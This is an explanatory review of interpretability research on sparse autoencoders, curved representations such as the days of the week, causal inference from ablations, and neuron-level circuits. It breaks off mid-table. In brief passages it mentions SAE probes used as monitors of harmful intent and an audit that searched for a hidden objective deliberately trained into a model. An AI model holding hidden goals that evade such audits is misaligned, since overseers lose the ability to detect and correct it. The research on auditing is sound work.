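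Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that probing was the wrong test. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not beat a linear probe, because a detector built from a few understandable concepts need not generalise better than one built from many. A DeepMind researcher replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so a large gap counts against SAEs whether the model lacks such a concept or the SAE failed to find it. Both points seem right, which makes the experiment good evidence about which tool to use for a monitor but much weaker evidence about whether the features match the model's own concepts.

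Marks thinks interpretability is most useful when researchers know what to remove but have no data that isolate it. In one of his group's experiments, a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies had learned to rely on gender. The researchers removed the features that a person judged to be about gender, without using examples labelled by gender. He concedes that simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, which makes this task weaker evidence for the method.

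### Finding concepts nobody listed

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the mixed record. In the tests where SAEs did worse than other methods, the researcher named a concept and used each method to detect or produce it. An SAE is at a disadvantage there because its features are calculated from the activations and can't contain information the activations lack. In the more successful uses, the researcher did not know which concept to look for.

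One such use is generating hypotheses from text. To find out what makes people click on headlines, researchers trained an SAE on vectors that represent the headlines, picked the features that best predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. It also tolerates unreliable features. If a feature suggests that headlines about protest attract readers, a researcher can label which headlines are about protest and test the idea without using the feature again. The living-room feature would be a poor detector, but it could still give a researcher the idea of checking for living rooms.

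Another use is tracing how a model reaches its output. After Claude wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". Interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. A researcher probably wouldn't have thought to train a probe for rabbits at that point in the text.

SAEs are not the only way to find something unexpected, however. Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative when teams looked for a hidden objective that Anthropic had deliberately trained into a model. The distinction between known and unknown concepts also does not fully explain the results, since Arad's and Jørgensen's teams improved them for known concepts by choosing features differently.

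Research on both uses continued through 2026. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares models using a fixed set of sparse features and tests the differences it finds with interventions. Anthropic was still developing new kinds of SAE in June, according to that month's *Circuits Updates*. In August, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reported that choosing features by activation statistics alone gives suboptimal steering across several methods and tasks. In November, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trained features to predict the next layer's features, partly because features trained only for reconstruction need not be useful for steering.

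The quality of the dictionaries also remains in doubt. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of four recent SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Such a dictionary could fail to detect a concept because it has no feature for that concept.

### Five principles for inferring a mechanism

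In November 2026, Hu and colleagues set out how researchers should get from observations like these to claims about mechanisms. They start from the caution that every inference depends on how researchers measure, then give five principles:

1. Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. Someone who finds a selective neuron should check whether the wider population carries the same computation, and someone who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons are enough.
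2. Separate information that a system represents from information it uses. Researchers can decode the category of a picture from much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the picture.
3. Separate causal relevance from causal role. An ablation may show that a component matters without showing what it does.
4. Separate the roles of components from their organisation. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a mouse's premotor cortex while it planned a movement, the activity there soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the end of the delay. Each side can apparently hold the plan and restore the other.
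5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and training runs, then reconsider the original unit. For unstable SAE features, the region they share between runs may be a better unit than any single feature.

Most of the comparisons with baselines address the second principle, but only indirectly, because a feature can detect a human concept poorly and still matter to the model. The test with hex codes addresses the third principle, since the researchers used feature A's connections to predict which question it would affect. The principles are most useful for identifying which claim an experiment supports. They don't specify how much evidence is enough for any step, and Hu and colleagues don't test them on a new case.

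### Birdsong and self-repair

An intervention alone does not settle a component's role. In zebra finches, for example, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once. Permanently destroying the same region also disrupts the song at first, but the song then recovers. The immediate disruption suggests that the bird needs the region to sing, while the recovery suggests that it can sing without it.

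Hu and colleagues explain that suddenly silencing a brain region also disturbs the circuits that normally receive its signals, so the immediate effect combines the loss of the region's own function with the malfunction of those circuits. Recovery is ambiguous too, because other parts of the brain may have adjusted to the loss.

Language models can adjust too, within a single pass. When researchers ablate an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, later components partly compensate. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer and a later component adds 1. If the later component adds 3 once the head is gone, the total falls only from 4 to 3, and this drop of 1 understates the head's normal contribution of 3. This self-repair differs from the redundancy in image classifiers, where a copy of a unit was already active before the ablation. The size of the self-repair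 also varies between inputs, so a single average can hide it.

Unlike neuroscientists, interpretability researchers can hold the later components at their pre-ablation values, which separates the head's direct contribution from the rest of the network's response. They can also replace a component's activity with its activity on a different prompt. This is less likely than setting the activity to an extreme value to put the model in a state it never normally reaches.

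Both problems could affect the green features. Inhibiting feature A may have had no effect on the question about grass because later features compensated for its loss. The hex result makes this less likely, since it shows that the inhibition was strong enough to have an effect and that A has a different function, but self-repair may vary between the two prompts. Feature B's effect, by contrast, could be a result of disruption. The researchers inhibited features by multiplying their activations by a negative number, which gives them values they never have in normal use, and this could disturb later features much as sudden silencing disturbs a finch's song. The model still named a colour, which suggests a specific effect rather than general disruption. A stronger test would set B to the value it takes when the question is about the sky, and check whether the features for naming green become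 inactive while those for grass stay active.

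## 2024 to 2026: curved structures in language models

Inhibiting one feature at a time, as in the test with the two green features, makes sense if each concept has its own direction. But the values of some variables lie along a curve in a model's activity space. Several features then represent the variable together, and no single feature contains the curve. Neuroscientists faced the same problem with grid cells, whose joint activity forms a torus that can't be found in any single cell.

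### The days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to search for multi-dimensional features. An SAE could rebuild a two-dimensional concept from two always-active features, but the sparsity penalty favours using more features, each covering part of the concept. These features point in similar directions, so the researchers grouped the SAE's features by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They then looked for shapes that no rotation of the axes could split into two independent parts, or into parts that are never active together.

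Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, they found three in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century lay in order around a circle. On an ideal circle, day number d, with Monday as 0, has the coordinates

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

A feature that points at Monday then activates at 1 on Monday and 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday. The other four days give negative totals, which the encoder sets to zero. These activations follow a motor cell's cosine tuning curve with the lower part cut off. The feature's strongest examples would all mention Monday, so a researcher would label it "Monday" and miss the order of the days.

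To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then moved the model's activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. Two dimensions therefore carry most of the information about the day that these models use for the task. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of 49 right, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

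Engels and colleagues found few other shapes they could interpret. They don't know whether such shapes are rare or their method missed them.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) showed that Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition, not by rotation around a circle. Rotation was a natural guess, because adding two days is the same as turning the circle of weekdays by 103 degrees. But when asked for the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. The addition happens in layer 18, and the answer's place on the circle of months can't be read reliably at the same token position until layers 22 to 25.

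The researchers tested this by copying activity between prompts. When they copied the relevant part of the activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from a question about months into an addition problem, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never output a month.

The sum has its own circular codes, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, 4 and 14 share a position. Curved codes therefore take part in the calculation, but the circle of months only supplies the input and later represents the answer. This is consistent with the earlier intervention, which showed that models read the day from the circle but did not show that they add by rotating it.

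### How a model knows when to break a line

In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails, a line ends when the next word would not fit. A language model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how long the line is. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the line breaks well at every width.

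The model first counts the characters since the last line break. Several attention heads each contribute a rough estimate based on the number and length of the tokens. Ten features respond to different ranges of the count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular place. The average activations for the 150 possible counts lie along a twisting curve, and six axes account for 95% of their variance. The curve's intrinsic dimension is therefore one and its embedding dimension is about six.

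Although a linear decoder can read the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), a single axis would be a poor way to store it. The 150 values would either be too close together to tell apart or need an enormous range. Giving each value its own axis would waste most of the space.

The model then compares the count with the line width, which has a similar curve. A simplified version with circles shows how. Suppose that each character moves the count, and each character of width moves the width, by 2 degrees. An attention head turns the count by a further 10 degrees, or five characters, and takes the dot product of the two positions:

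cos(2°·(width − count − 5))

In this example, the attention head's score is largest when five characters remain in the line, whatever the line's width. If the character count and line width lay on a single axis, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising with no peak at the end of the line. The peak here is broad, with a score of 1 when five characters remain and 0.98 when none do. The extra dimensions of the real curve make the peak sharper, and the model also combines several heads that turn the curve by different amounts. One of these heads alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

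Finally, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the predicted next word. It represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular sets of dimensions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. A boundary derived from average activations predicted real line breaks with a score of 0.91, where chance is 0.5.

Three interventions support this account:

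1. Removing the six dimensions of the count made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly affected other tokens. Removing six random dimensions served as the baseline.
2. Replacing the count in those six dimensions with a different one changed whether the model broke the line.
3. The symbols "@@" mark a position in listings of code changes, and some of the counting heads attend to them there. Inserting them into ordinary text distracted these heads and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 pairs of characters that the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

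The third test is especially good because the researchers used the mechanism to predict a new error. They probably could not have predicted it from the label of any one feature.

Features were still essential to the discovery. The researchers had first tried probes without them and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the count and the line width were separate variables. They conclude that features and curves can describe the same computation, but that the description with features has many more pieces, which they call a "complexity tax". *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the line-wrapping task with open models and finds that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

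### Capture, shattering and dilution

Each of the ten count features covers part of their curve, and the parts overlap. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how often SAEs split curves this way and whether they could represent them better. They model an activation vector as a sum of points, each from a different curve or surface. An ordinary feature is the special case where the curve is a straight ray.

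A dictionary can represent a curve in three ways. In capture, a small, fixed group of features spans all the dimensions that the curve occupies, and the same group is active everywhere on it. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the curve, and few are active at once. In dilution, many features overlap, several are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole curve. For the circle of weekdays, the three cases might look like this:

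| | Features for the circle | Active on a Monday | Pairs of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2 | 2 | Active together |
| Shattering | 7 | 1 | Exclude each other |
| Dilution | 20 | 5 | Some of each |

Bhalla and colleagues prove that a dictionary captures a curve that needs k dimensions if k of its features span exactly those dimensions, the reconstruction error is small, and

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

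where μ, the dictionary's coherence, is the largest cosine between any two of its directions, ignoring the sign. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so any two directions must be at least 71 degrees apart. For the six dimensions of the character count, the limit is 1/11, or about 85 degrees.

This condition is hard to meet. A dictionary that has shattered the circle of weekdays into seven features, one per day, fails it because neighbouring features are only 51 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.62. The proof also assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the active features, which a trained encoder may not match. Because activations can't be negative, two features at right angles can cover only a quarter of a circle centred on zero unless a constant shift is added, like the resting rate in the light and tone example. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary that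 fails it could still capture a curve.

In a test with artificial data, the researchers placed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions and added them together four at a time. Sparse autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four features were active per example. When fewer features were active, unrelated shapes shared features, and when more were active, many redundant features covered each point.

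### Years that share a last digit

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: the standard kind with a penalty on activity, TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features. They tested the SAEs on concepts that vary by degrees or in a cycle, such as temperature, age, colour, the day and the year.

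For each concept, the researchers added features one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how much of the curve the features could reconstruct together. If an SAE had captured a circle, two features would have been enough. But the reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions each curve needed, which showed that the SAEs were in the state of dilution.

The researchers also plotted each feature's activation against the year, which gives a tuning curve in the original sense. Some features were active over a stretch of years, such as a decade, and others whenever the year ended in a particular digit. Someone who saw 1907, 1947 and 1987 among the strongest examples of a feature might correctly label it "years ending in 7", but would not learn that Llama also places 1986 next to 1987.

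The repeating features may partly reflect how the model tokenizes years. Llama 3.1 splits a four-digit year into its first three digits and its last one, and the researchers recorded the activity at the last token. A feature that is active every ten years could therefore partly be a detector for a single token, such as "7".

### Regrouping features by when they are active

If the pieces of a curve are scattered over a dictionary, researchers need a way to put them back together. Engels and colleagues grouped features by direction, but features for distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets and neuroscientists had applied to groups of neurons by 2006. It assigns each pattern of active and inactive features a probability:

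p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ·sᵢ·sⱼ + Σ hᵢ·sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, and hᵢ accounts for how often it is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. For two features on their own, it is

J = ¼·ln(both × neither / (only the first × only the second))

where each term is a number of tokens. Suppose that in a million tokens, a Monday feature and a Tuesday feature are each active alone 20,000 times and together only 4 times. Unrelated features that are equally common would coincide about 400 times and have a coupling of zero, but these two have a coupling of −1.2. The full model fits all the couplings at once, so it can discount two features that coincide only because both accompany a third.

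The algorithm then looks for groups with strong couplings, whether positive or negative. Negative couplings matter because the pieces of a shattered curve belong together but are almost never active together. In one SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

There is little evidence that the Ising model works better than simpler methods. The researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Grouping the features by direction failed, but grouping them by the probability that one is active when another is active worked about as well as the Ising model.

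Bhalla and colleagues describe regrouping as "a workaround, not a solution". Many features have mixed selectivity, which blurs the couplings. Dilution also produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings with no clear pattern. The researchers would prefer a method that learns curves and surfaces directly, rather than learning directions and assembling them afterwards.

### Does curvature explain the earlier failures?

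Bhalla and colleagues argue that three known weaknesses of SAEs follow from curved codes. Features differ between training runs because many sets of features can cover the same curve. Steering with one feature works badly because it pushes the activity off the curve. Automatic labels are poor because one feature makes little sense without the others.

The first explanation has the most support. Across different kinds of SAE, individual features matched poorly, but their joint activity along a given curve matched well. This does not show how many of the unstable features in an ordinary dictionary belong to curves.

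Curvature explains less about steering. In *AxBench*, a single direction trained for steering worked far better than an SAE feature chosen by its label. Both methods push the model's activity along a straight line, so curvature alone can't explain the gap. It also doesn't easily explain why the feature for "living room" didn't activate on the French phrase.

Bhalla and colleagues partly accept a defence of SAEs, which is that if an SAE rebuilds the activations accurately, its features must still contain the geometry, and the only problem is that people can't see it in any one feature. The line-length study supports this defence, because dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the ranges develop from a fixed point at the start of the line. If so, the pieces of a curve can be stable after all. But the SAEs on Llama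 left roughly 15% of the variance unexplained, and some of the geometry could be in that part.

A curved plot doesn't prove that the curve is the basic unit. If a model's activity is a sum of fixed directions, as Peng and colleagues assume, a few directions whose strengths change in a coordinated way could also trace a curve. Their uniqueness theorem is less helpful here because it requires every combination of features to occur, and no ordinary sentence places an event fully on both Monday and Thursday. Many concepts may still be single directions. Nobody has found a similar curve for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, and the curves found so far mostly concern numbers, dates, colours and other variables with a natural order.

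### Steering along the curve

If the model uses the whole curve, moving activations along it should work better than moving them in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer, then moved the model's activations from one answer to another by each route.

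On an ideal circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre, at 0.22 of the radius, where the days are hard to tell apart. In the experiment, the straight path made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours, while the curved path led through Tuesday and Wednesday. The model's outputs strayed from its normal ones by a total of 0.34 on the curved path and 0.93 on the straight one, and the average improvement over days, months, letters and ages was 2.8-fold. Both paths end at the same point, so the curved path is better only for the intermediate steps and doesn't help someone who only wants the model to say "Thursday".

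The points between two days probably don't mean anything either. Engels and colleagues had reported that "very early on Monday" moves the activity a little towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this with clock times and found a shift of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They then moved the activity halfway to the next day and asked the model what time a train leaves. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between early and late times, changed it by one to two hours.

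When a prompt left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activity mostly stayed at the angle of one of the two days rather than between them. It moved towards the centre as the odds became more even.

Gupta and colleagues could also explain why Wurgaft and colleagues had seen smooth changes. Wurgaft's team steered in layer 28 of 32, where the activity translates almost directly into output probabilities. When Gupta's team steered in layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. But the day of the week has only seven values, so the result may not hold for a continuous variable. For temperature, which is continuous, Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama's descriptions of the weather changed smoothly as they moved its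 activity along the curve.

### Controls for curves

The dispute over rotations in motor cortex showed that a curve in a plot of neural activity can come from the analysis or from simple properties of the data. Curves found in language models could arise in the same ways, and researchers who study them have adopted some of the same controls.

The plots usually show averages. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) warns that the averages for each value can lie near a line or curve even if single tokens do not. Gupta and colleagues checked single tokens in 32,799 excerpts from web pages. At first, the activity for each day of the week was scattered over a region almost as wide as the gap between neighbouring days. They then made seven versions of each excerpt, one for each day, and subtracted the average activity of the seven from each version to remove the effect of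 the surrounding text. The activity then formed seven clusters with almost nothing between them.

A flexible method may also find a curve in any data. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) shuffles the labels and repeats the analysis, and the fit becomes much worse. This rules out pure overfitting, but shuffling also destroys the similarity in activity between similar values, which can be enough to create a curve. When Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points in six dimensions that attracted their close neighbours and repelled all others, the points formed a rippled curve like the one for the character count. A stricter control would follow Elsayed and Cunningham's surrogate data and keep the similarity between neighbouring values while randomising everything else.

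Curved structures may also come from the text itself. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) predicts the curve for historical years from how often words occur together. A model could therefore acquire such a curve by learning which words appear in similar contexts, even if it never calculates with dates. Training an SAE on a network with random weights, the control that Heap and colleagues used for feature labels, would not show whether a model uses the curve, because a random network has not learned those statistics. Researchers have to change the curve during a task that should depend on it and compare the effect with that of an equally large change elsewhere, as the line-length study did when it removed six random dimensions.

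## 2026: the return to individual neurons in language models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn different features each time it is trained on the same model, but the model's neurons stay the same. Researchers had passed over those neurons because most looked uninterpretable. In 2026, several groups checked again whether they were, using newer models and better tools.

### Neurons with a gate

These studies look at the neurons in a part of each layer called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). In most recent models, such a neuron computes two weighted sums of the activation vector, a gate g and an input u, and combines them:

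a = SiLU(g)·u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU hardly changes large positive numbers and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where a is its activation and w is its output vector, a list of numbers that is the same for every input. If g is 2 and u is 3, a is 5.3. If g is 2 and u is −3, a is −5.3, and the neuron adds a vector that points in the opposite direction to w. If g is −2 and u is −3, a is only 0.7.

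A list of the highest activations therefore covers only part of what a gated neuron does. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that the two signs can combine in four ways, sometimes with quite different functions. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes neurons by their input and output together. In all 12 models it covers, neurons in the early and middle layers tend to enrich the residual stream, while those in later layers tend to remove information from it.

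### Circuits of about 200 neurons

A circuit is a small set of units, with the connections between them, that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. Researchers had mostly traced circuits through SAE features because they assumed a circuit of neurons would be far too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested that assumption on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

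Their main task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". The model's lead, m, is its score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. They measured it in four conditions: with the whole model intact (m_all), with every unit held at its average activation (m_none), with only the circuit's units left free (m_circuit), and with only the circuit's units held at their averages (m_rest). Two ratios then grade the circuit:

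faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

If the four leads are 4, 0, 3.6 and 0.2, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness detects the kind of redundancy that hid the effect of single ablations in image classifiers, because a duplicate unit outside the circuit would keep m_rest high.

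Arora and colleagues chose units using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns, then tested them on 40 new pairs. One of their two changes to the usual method was to represent the neuron basis by the activations a. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output, which is the sum of all the a·w terms. No nonlinear function acts on those entries separately, so they have no special status. Using the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

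Second, they changed how they estimated each unit's importance. The common method, integrated gradients, averages the slope of m over several steps between two versions of a sentence, and it is noisy in deep models. Their alternative, RelP, holds the model's nonlinear steps at the values they take for one input, so a single calculation gives every neuron's share of m. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has about 459,000 neurons at each token. SAE circuits of similar size did about equally well, even though they could include a term for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

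The result removes the main practical reason for preferring features when tracing circuits. But it is based only on the number of units in a circuit, so a circuit of 200 neurons would score the same whether or not people could interpret them. To find out what the neurons do, Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made it name the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the state, rather than its capital, the model's top answer.

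Picking 23 of the circuit's 257 neurons for their clear descriptions resembles the way physiologists once picked cells. The interventions show that those 23 matter, but the circuit also contains 234 others. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Shared neurons in larger models

If neurons are meaningful units, separately trained models should share some of them. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of language models on the same 10 million tokens and correlated the activity of every neuron in one model with that of every neuron in the other. They called two neurons Rosetta neurons if each was the other's best match.

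The number of these shared neurons grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls to about a fifth of what it was in the smaller model. Untrained networks had few shared neurons, and the number showed no trend with size.

The shared neurons also became more selective in larger models. Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output vector with the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary and measured how much a few tokens stood out. In Pythia models, this measure rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed near zero for the rest. In image models, GPT-5.4 judged whether each neuron's top 20 images had one thing in common. The proportion of neurons that passed rose with size among shared neurons and fell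 among the others.

Their explanation is that features compete for a limited budget of clarity. Suppose that the r-th most important feature has an importance proportional to 1/r^β, and that making a feature clearer brings diminishing returns. The best allocation gives it a clarity of

s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

or zero if r is above the cut-off r₀. When β is 2, quadrupling the number of neurons only doubles the cut-off:

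| Rank of the feature | Clarity when r₀ = 100 | Clarity when r₀ = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 399 |
| 50 | 3 | 15 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

Common features become very clear, a few rarer ones become readable, and the many other rare features remain mixed. The derivation assumes superposition, so its fit to the data can't show that superposition is the cause.

Dravid and colleagues used a single shared neuron from Pythia 6.9B to pick JavaScript out of a collection of code in several languages. It had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and both missed items and false alarms lower the score. An unshared neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, only slightly above the 0.06 for random selection. When they trained GPT-2 on the code the shared neuron selected, it predicted JavaScript almost as well as when trained on correctly labelled data.

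### The cat-and-car neuron

Dravid and colleagues describe a minority of clear neurons in a large mixed population. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are clear. He calls his essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-authored *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that helped turn the field away from neurons.

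The early case against neurons rested on two examples from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One neuron responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", according to the original description quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. In the other example, which Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, a clear car detector feeds several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing information about cars among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

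Cammarata now thinks both examples were misread. The storage explanation requires a later neuron to combine the dog neurons in a way that recovers the car, and he reports that none does. He therefore sees the circuit as ordinary generalisation and composition. He also knows of no other published circuit with the same structure, so a widely accepted idea about vision networks had rested on a single case.

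He attributes most apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds meanings during training that are related to those it already has. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think the first and last were unrelated.

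The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed the worst case, with almost no readable neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look even more confused. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and found 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest networks had broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger networks divided into specific cars. They did not have the strangest mixtures of unrelated things, as they should if a shortage of neurons forces such things together.

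The retraining is his best evidence, because it changes the architecture and keeps the size and data fixed. It shows that a readable network of that size is possible, but not what the original network was doing. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to early layers of InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons. The SAEs also split some mixed neurons into simpler parts. By contrast, *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) summarises Cammarata's essay as reporting that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons. The two findings need to be compared on the same layers, with the same test for what counts as a copy.

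Anthropic had earlier tried to make neurons more readable with an activation function called SoLU. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes the hypothesis that it created two tiers of features. The readable ones dominated the neurons' strong activations, while the others remained in weak activations that a later step scaled back up. A redesigned InceptionV1 could similarly look readable while other features remain in its weak activations.

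Readable neurons would not rule out superposition, because a network could also store other features along directions that span multiple neurons.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's boldest figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, in which he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. About 90% of poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In OpenAI's 2023 project, which he had started, GPT-4 wrote explanations for the neurons of GPT-2. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 of about 307,000 explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity.

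These two numbers measure different things. The older test required an explanation to predict how a neuron's activation varies. The newer audit checks whether the things that activate a pole belong together, giving most weight to strong activations. Newer models and better tools may account for much of the difference between the numbers, but so may the change in what was measured. Cammarata says that the result depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what counts as one thing, and he advises against relying on a single score.

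That flexibility is a weakness, because a person who expects a connection can find one between many pairs of topics. One neuron responded to the *Titanic* and seemed to have unrelated functions too, but on inspection it was often active where "boat" was the next word. This was a good correction, since the first tool had used only the preceding text. To measure how often people find accidental connections, the audit needs raters who don't know whether two passages come from the same pole or from different ones.

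### Removing the weakest 92% of activations

Goodfire published a more technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts.

Tigges and colleagues first kept only the strongest 7.8% of the experts' activations at each token and set the rest to zero. The model's loss in predicting text rose by 2.9%. This partly addresses the worry about weak activations, since most of them contribute little on average. However, removing them can still have a large effect on a particular ability. The paper describes a further step that restores reasoning by using double-negative activations, which are weak activations that a neuron produces when g and u are both negative.

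Next, they traced which earlier units drove a neuron and which later ones used its output, across many texts. They grouped these small circuits into "modes", each a distinct way in which the model uses the neuron. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron's main mode was for Colorado, and it had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They include random directions, which are random mixtures of neurons, as a baseline for this analysis. This is the right kind of control, because a neuron's having a single mode supports the neuron basis only to the extent that random directions have more.

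Finally, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, and other tests used only that description:

1. A model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy. The comparison was with random text, which makes this easy, because hardly any random passage mentions Colorado.
2. A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers could have repaired after removing the neuron.
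3. A model wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The third test is the most convincing, because a label that merely summarised the top examples would be unlikely to lead to stronger ones.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that the sparsity figures came from one model, and measured 23 others and variants between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and found how many neurons each model needed. Within the four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number:

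| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
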